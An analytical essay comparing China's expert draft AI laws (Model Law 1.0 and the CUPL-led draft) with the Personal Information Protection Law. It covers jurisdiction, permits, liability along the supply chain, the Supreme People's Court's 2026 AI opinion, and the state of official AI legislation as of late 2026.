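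Han Xuzhi, one of the CUPL-led drafters, defends this test in the joint essays by Yang and colleagues. AI and its consequences cross borders, so Han recommends "protective jurisdiction", under which a state regulates foreign conduct that threatens its interests. Han compares this with the EU AI Act, which covers AI whose output is used in the EU. Han does cite the PIPL on a related point, along with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, as a precedent for regulating an activity from beginning to end.

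Suppose a company in California sells a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. It blocks users in China and handles no information about people there. The PIPL would not apply, but both AI drafts could, because someone might use the model to attack Chinese networks. If the company released the model free and open source, the CUPL-led draft would exempt it (Article 95).

Article 41 of Model Law 1.0 would also require this company to set up a dedicated office in China or appoint a representative there, and to give the regulator the contact details. This closely matches Article 53 of the PIPL. The GDPR also requires a representative, but does not offer a dedicated office as an alternative. IFLR noted that the draft PIPL did not specify whether a law firm could serve as the representative, and Article 41 does not specify this either.

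The duty to appoint a representative makes more sense in the PIPL, where it falls mainly on companies that serve or analyze people in China. Under the Model Law's wider test, a company that had deliberately avoided China could still need a representative there. A representative would not be enough for AI on the negative list, because Article 25 of the Model Law restricts permits to legal entities established in China whose main person in charge is a Chinese citizen.

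The Model Law also adapts the PIPL's blacklist. Under Article 42 of the PIPL, if foreign organizations or individuals violate Chinese citizens' rights over personal information or endanger national security or the public interest, the cyberspace authority can put them on a list, publish it, and restrict or ban the supply of personal information to them. Article 59 of Model Law 1.0, in DigiChina's translation, follows the same steps but restricts the listed parties' AI activities in China. It also places them on the "Negative List", which otherwise covers only products and services. Model Law 1.0 apparently adapts the PIPL's clause without adjusting it to its own system. The CUPL-led draft has neither a blacklist nor a duty to appoint a representative.

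The PIPL and both AI drafts have similar clauses on reciprocal measures, but the clauses differ in scope. Article 43 of the PIPL concerns discrimination against China in the protection of personal information. Article 60 of Model Law 1.0 concerns research, investment and trade related to AI. Article 26 of the Data Security Law also refers to investment and trade, so it is more likely than the PIPL to be the source of Article 60. Article 79 of the CUPL-led draft covers measures against Chinese citizens or organizations over developing, providing or using AI, and does not closely follow either the PIPL or the Data Security Law.

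### Permits, critical AI and general-purpose AI

Both AI drafts reserve their heaviest duties for certain classes of AI, and these classes do not come from the PIPL. The criteria for the Model Law's negative list closely follow Article 21 of the Data Security Law. That article grades data by two things:

- its importance to economic and social development
- the harm to national security, the public interest, individuals or organizations if someone tampers with it, destroys it, leaks it, or illegally obtains or uses it

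Article 23 of Model Law 1.0 replaces data with AI and leaks with attacks, and adds harm to the economic order. The formula suits data better than AI, because AI can also cause harm when it works as its provider intended. Article 61 of the CUPL-led draft keeps the importance test but covers any harm the AI may cause.

Model Law 1.0 requires a company to get a permit before it develops AI on the negative list. The PIPL has no general equivalent and lets companies handle personal information without prior approval in most cases. Its closest requirement is the state security assessment for certain transfers abroad. To get a permit under Model Law 1.0, a company must show that it has qualified staff, adequate funding, an emergency plan, and systems for quality control, data security and ethics review. The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for a decision, which it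 can extend by 10. The company must apply again if technical improvements or new kinds of users change the risk.

Version 1.0 required providers of all other AI to file with the regulator. Zhou Hui explains in the essays by Yang and colleagues that Version 2.0 limited filing to services above a certain number of users and exempted companies that only develop AI. Zhou wanted to reduce the cost of reviews and permits while controlling the main risks. Version 3.0 kept the negative list, the permits and filing, and the duties of developers and providers, according to Zhou and colleagues.

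Under the CUPL-led draft, a provider must register within seven working days of learning that the regulator has classified its AI as critical. The provider needs a permit only if another law requires one. Wang and colleagues see this as a deliberate move away from the negative list, intended to reduce the burden on companies at an early stage.

Besides the annual assessment, several duties for critical AI follow the 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure. Companies must plan, build and operate security measures together with the system, give priority to secure and trustworthy suppliers, and report mergers and dissolutions to the regulator (Articles 51 and 57). The drafters took the role of person in charge from the PIPL and much of the rest from the infrastructure regulations.

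The drafts also require developers to help providers meet their obligations, such as a provider's duty to explain how its AI works (Model Law 1.0 Articles 35 and 36, CUPL-led draft Article 33). The entrusted party's duty to assist the handler under the PIPL is a distant precedent. But an entrusted party follows the handler's instructions, whereas an AI developer may sell the same model to thousands of providers without taking instructions from any of them.

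Article 77 of the CUPL-led draft has no counterpart in the PIPL. It applies to general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can use in many fields. Developers would have to make it safe through "value alignment", or making a system act in accordance with human values, and other technical means. They would also have to assess its safety regularly in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator. These duties concern the system's capabilities, whether or not it handles personal information.

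## Does a design made for data protection suit AI?

A company that already follows the PIPL has done part of what either AI draft would require. Hunter Dorwart made this point about Model Law 1.0 in Webster and Zhou's 2023 forum. A firm can add disclosures about its AI to its privacy policy, write one impact assessment for several laws, and keep training logs with its records of data handling. It can also build on the security measures, regulatory reporting and responsible staff it already has.

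Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, argues more broadly for reuse in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview on AI legislation. Dai says China has developed mature tools by regulating social media, online games and e-commerce, and can reuse them for AI. Dai does not single out the PIPL, but that law's rule for large platforms, which the CASS team adapted for foundation models, is a tool of this kind.

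AI law and data protection law also address harms to many of the same people, such as rejected job applicants and employees whose likenesses are copied. In April 2026, Chinese media reported that a company had turned a departed employee into a digital human that went on working. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), Wu Xuan, a legal scholar at Shanghai Normal University, discusses such practices and says that employees' voiceprints, faces and distinctive ways of speaking are personal information, so a company needs consent to collect them. This requirement applies even without an AI law.

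### The PIPL in practice

Dorwart wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had enforced the PIPL's rules on automated decision-making. The best-documented AI case since then involves a different part of the law. In September 2025, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau found that a company selling training data services for generative AI had handled facial data and other sensitive biometric information without the required impact assessment. Local police penalized the company and ordered it to correct the violation. Procuratorate Daily did not name the company or report the size of the penalty, so it is hard to judge how much the case would deter others.

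The police could act at the start of the AI supply chain, before any finished model had harmed anyone, but only because the data included people's faces. If the company had supplied computer code with no personal information, the PIPL would not have applied.

Regulators have acted against AI on a much larger scale under other rules. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's digest *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). The campaign covered misuse in general, so the figure does not measure PIPL enforcement.

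The courts have gone further in applying the PIPL to AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article opinion guiding courts throughout China in AI disputes. Because China has no AI law, the court based its guidance on existing statutes, including the PIPL and the Civil Code.

Article 6 of the opinion covers training AI on personal information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public. Such training generally does not infringe their rights if the developer stays within a "reasonable scope" and they have not clearly refused. If the use has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the developer needs consent as the law requires. Article 27 of the PIPL already contains these rules for handling public information.

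The court's main addition is a list of factors for deciding what is reasonable:

- whether the handling is necessary and appropriate for the model's function
- the type and sensitivity of the information, and the possible effect on the person
- the setting in which the person published it, and the uses they could reasonably expect

Judges had found "reasonable scope" hard to apply, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). If an engineer posts a résumé on a public website, training a general language model on it would probably fall within that scope. Training a tool that tells employers which engineers are likely to quit would be much harder to defend, because the engineer would not expect that use and could lose a job over it.

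Faces and voices remain a problem because the PIPL requires separate consent for handling sensitive personal information, which includes biometric data. The lawyer You Yunting (2026), in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, describes two ways to read the rules. On the strict reading, developers need separate consent to train on any public photograph of a face. On the lenient reading, an ordinary photograph is sensitive only if someone uses it to identify a person or in a way that harms the person's dignity. You Yunting thinks the Supreme People's Court prefers the lenient reading but could not say so openly because of the PIPL's wording, and expects AI companies to continue to keep their training data secret.

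The opinion also strengthens the rules that Dorwart thought nobody was enforcing. Its Article 2 directs courts to protect people's right to know and to choose in automated decision-making. A business that uses algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or terms for the same product is liable for the resulting harm, as China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports. The wording follows the first rule in Article 24 of the PIPL. Customers now have clearer grounds to sue, but they still have to find out that others paid less.

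### Several companies instead of one handler

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant from a provider that adapted another company's foundation model, and the assistant misreads a scan. The cause could be the developer's training data, the provider's changes or the way the hospital used the product. The PIPL assigns responsibility according to who decided why and how to handle the patient's information. That points to the hospital, which may have had the least control over the error.

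Dorwart expected the PIPL's roles of handler and entrusted party to be hard to fit together with the AI draft's roles, especially when companies divide liability in their contracts. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, saw the draft's roles as an improvement. China's Interim Measures for generative AI treat both upstream and downstream companies as service providers, while Model Law 1.0 separates them. Chen thought the developer's duty to help providers would stop developers from using contract terms or business secrets to avoid responsibility.

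The Supreme People's Court has since taken a similar approach without an AI law. Under its opinion, judges should consider how well the developer, provider and user could each foresee, prevent or control the harm. They should also distinguish general-purpose models from specialized ones, and open models from closed ones. In Procuratorate Daily, Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that developers should be held responsible because they shape a model's output by choosing its training data, designing its algorithms and filtering its answers.

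Chen mainly criticized Model Law 1.0 for not treating open-source models differently, although the researchers who release them may be unable to afford continuing compliance. The CUPL-led draft later exempted free and open-source AI. The court's opinion is narrower, in that judges may excuse developers who offer code modules free and open source and disclose the modules' functions and security risks (An Ranran, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*).

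The long supply chain is therefore a good argument against copying the PIPL's handler into an AI law, but neither draft does that.

### Harms with no individual claimant

A harder test for the PIPL's design is a foundation model that can help an amateur plan an attack on a power grid. Suppose that its developer trained it without using personal information and that nobody has misused it yet. The tools that the drafts share with the PIPL would work unevenly:

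| Tool | Could it deal with the danger before an attack? |
|---|---|
| Access, correction and deletion | No, because the danger does not come from anyone's personal information |
| Explanation and refusal | No, because the model has not made a decision about anyone |
| Damages and public-interest lawsuits | No, because nobody's rights have been infringed yet |
| Incident notices | Only once the company discovers a problem |
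| Impact assessment | Not under the PIPL, but the CUPL-led draft's version covers security risks and the public interest |
| Audits | Possibly, since Model Law 1.0 extends them to algorithms and outputs |
| Outside supervisory body | Possibly, but Model Law 1.0 gives it no specific powers |

The individual rights do not help at all. The company duties can help, but mostly because the drafters changed what companies must examine. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had protected personal information would find nothing wrong with this model.

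The most direct tools are the negative-list permits in Model Law 1.0 and the safety assessments of general-purpose AI in the CUPL-led draft, neither of which comes from the PIPL. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also points to the Model Law's provisions on keeping AI under human control, even when it operates autonomously, but he notes that the Model Law does not specify how the government would draw up the negative list.

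Supporters of a PIPL-style law can reply that the PIPL does not depend entirely on individual claims, because regulators can inspect and fine a company even if nobody complains. An AI law could give regulators the same powers to enforce duties about dangerous capabilities, but it would have to set those duties first.

Another reply is that individual harms deserve priority because they are already happening. Johanna Costigan, a writer in the forum, criticizes people in the West who focus on worst-case scenarios and neglect known problems, and she thinks the Model Law avoids this mistake. These existing harms are a good reason to include individual rights in an AI law, but those rights would do nothing about the model in this example.

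### Explanation, correction and deletion

A company can find a customer's entry in a database and correct or delete it, but a trained model has no such entry, because training spreads the influence of one person's information across a vast number of numerical parameters. The most reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the information, which can be very expensive.

Article 47 of the PIPL partly addresses this difficulty. A handler that cannot delete information for technical reasons must stop processing it, except to store it and keep it secure. A handler can do this in a database by locking the entry, but it cannot lock one person's share of a model's parameters, so a strict reading might require it to stop using the whole model.

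The Supreme People's Court took a more practical approach in Article 7 of its opinion. If, for example, a chatbot keeps falsely telling users that a teacher has a criminal record, the teacher can notify the provider, giving proof of identity and initial evidence. The provider must then promptly take measures such as stopping the false output, or it is liable for the harm.

Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained that the duty begins with a notice because providers cannot foresee everything users will type or check every answer in advance, but can act once they know of a problem. The journalist Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, praises the rule for requiring only what companies can do.

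This remedy would help the teacher, whose problem is what the chatbot tells other people, but it would do less for someone who does not want to be in the model at all. You calls controls on output a surface barrier, because a model trained on public photographs can easily learn to match faces with names even if its provider blocks it from generating pictures of celebrities.

Explanations raise a similar problem. The rejected applicant wants to know why the software gave a low score, but its developer may not be able to say. The developer can more easily describe the training data, the training process and its tests. The court requires such evidence in copyright cases. Li Jian, who heads one of its intellectual property divisions, says developers who deny infringement must prove where their training data came from and how the model was trained and operates, because AI is complex and opaque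 and outsiders cannot obtain the evidence.

Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that this was the opinion's most groundbreaking provision because it lets courts see into AI's "black box". An AI law could extend it to cases like the applicant's. Records of how a company built and tested its software might show that the software scored women lower than men, even if nobody could fully explain a particular rejection.

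### Overlapping filings and divided regulators

The similarities between the PIPL and the AI drafts can also make compliance harder. Dorwart warned that firms would face overlapping filings and security assessments. Providers of certain recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI already have to register them with the Cyberspace Administration. By August 2024, it had more than 2,579 entries for deepfake and generative AI, according to Wang and colleagues. Under Model Law 1.0, a provider could reuse much of the content from that registration, but would also have to file its AI with the new AI regulator.

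Although the PIPL gave the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others kept their own powers over privacy. Mingli Shi, also in Webster and Zhou's forum, compared this to a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water. The CASS team proposed a National AI Office to avoid repeating the problem. Shi argued that the office would succeed only if the law gave it explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and limited the powers of existing agencies.

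Since then, more agencies have issued rules and guidance on AI. In April and May 2026 alone, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (May 2026) lists separate documents on:

- AI in drug regulation, from the drug regulator
- ethics reviews, from the industry ministry and nine other departments
- AI that imitates people, from the Cyberspace Administration and four others
- AI agents, from the Cyberspace Administration and two others

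Larry Catá Backer's blog (2026) reports that the financial regulator added 32 guidelines for banks and insurers in June. Even the 2025 penalty under the PIPL came from the police rather than the Cyberspace Administration.

Reporting to several regulators burdens a company, even though agencies coordinate when they issue rules jointly and a drug regulator knows more about medicine than a new AI office would. A single AI law could reduce that burden if it let one filing or assessment satisfy several regulators, but it would add to it if it merely put PIPL-style duties on top of the existing ones.

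### One AI law or many rules?

The Chinese scholars who discussed AI legislation in the press in 2026 disagreed mainly about whether China needs a single AI law yet. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, favors rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law later, a more gradual approach than that of the Model Law team at the same academy.

Zhi gives three reasons in the Legal Daily interview. Narrow rules have already worked in China, for example on algorithms and facial recognition. AI's uses differ so much that a comprehensive law could become too vague. Court cases, local laws and pilot programs can also provide experience for a national law. Zhi would still move some existing requirements, such as algorithm filing and security assessments, into higher-level legislation when the time is right.

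Other scholars take positions in between. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Procuratorate Daily that China should mostly adapt existing branches of law and keep revising them. Liu Yanhong of CUPL recommends combining a single law with scattered rules, and thinks the former does not suit AI's rapid development while the latter cannot control its risks systematically. Li Shiliang, a deputy to the National People's Congress, considers a comprehensive law necessary in the long run.

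Local legislation may be less useful as an experiment than Zhi hopes. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI laws as a way to explore future safety rules, and Hangzhou and Xiamen both published drafts for comment in July 2026. But Wang and colleagues found that earlier local rules mostly promoted the industry and repeated existing law.

### The state of official legislation

The central government has committed to a comprehensive AI law but has not given a date. In a legislative plan published on 11 May 2026, the State Council called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It directed the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allow.

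On 24 September 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of another expert draft of an AI law, with 99 articles in eight chapters, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The team had cut it from 174 articles in five rounds of revision over almost half a year.

Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said that the Zhejiang draft protects users' rights while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. The drafters evidently think an AI law should solve the problem of duplication, whereas Dorwart had worried that it would make the problem worse.

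On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the government plans to pursue a general law and narrower ones at the same time.

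Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session without adopting an AI law. It ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed a law on public-interest litigation by procuratorates, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Both of the scholars' drafts would rely on procuratorates to bring public-interest cases over AI.

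A newer official proposal deals only with data. On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for public comments on 12 measures to support AI, summarized in Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The measures would encourage companies to pay for data, clarify liability when data are transferred, and require a system for controlling risks from AI companies' output. They also address the relationship between "data handlers" and "entrusted parties", terms close to those of the PIPL. But the proposal is a policy document and would not replace an AI law.
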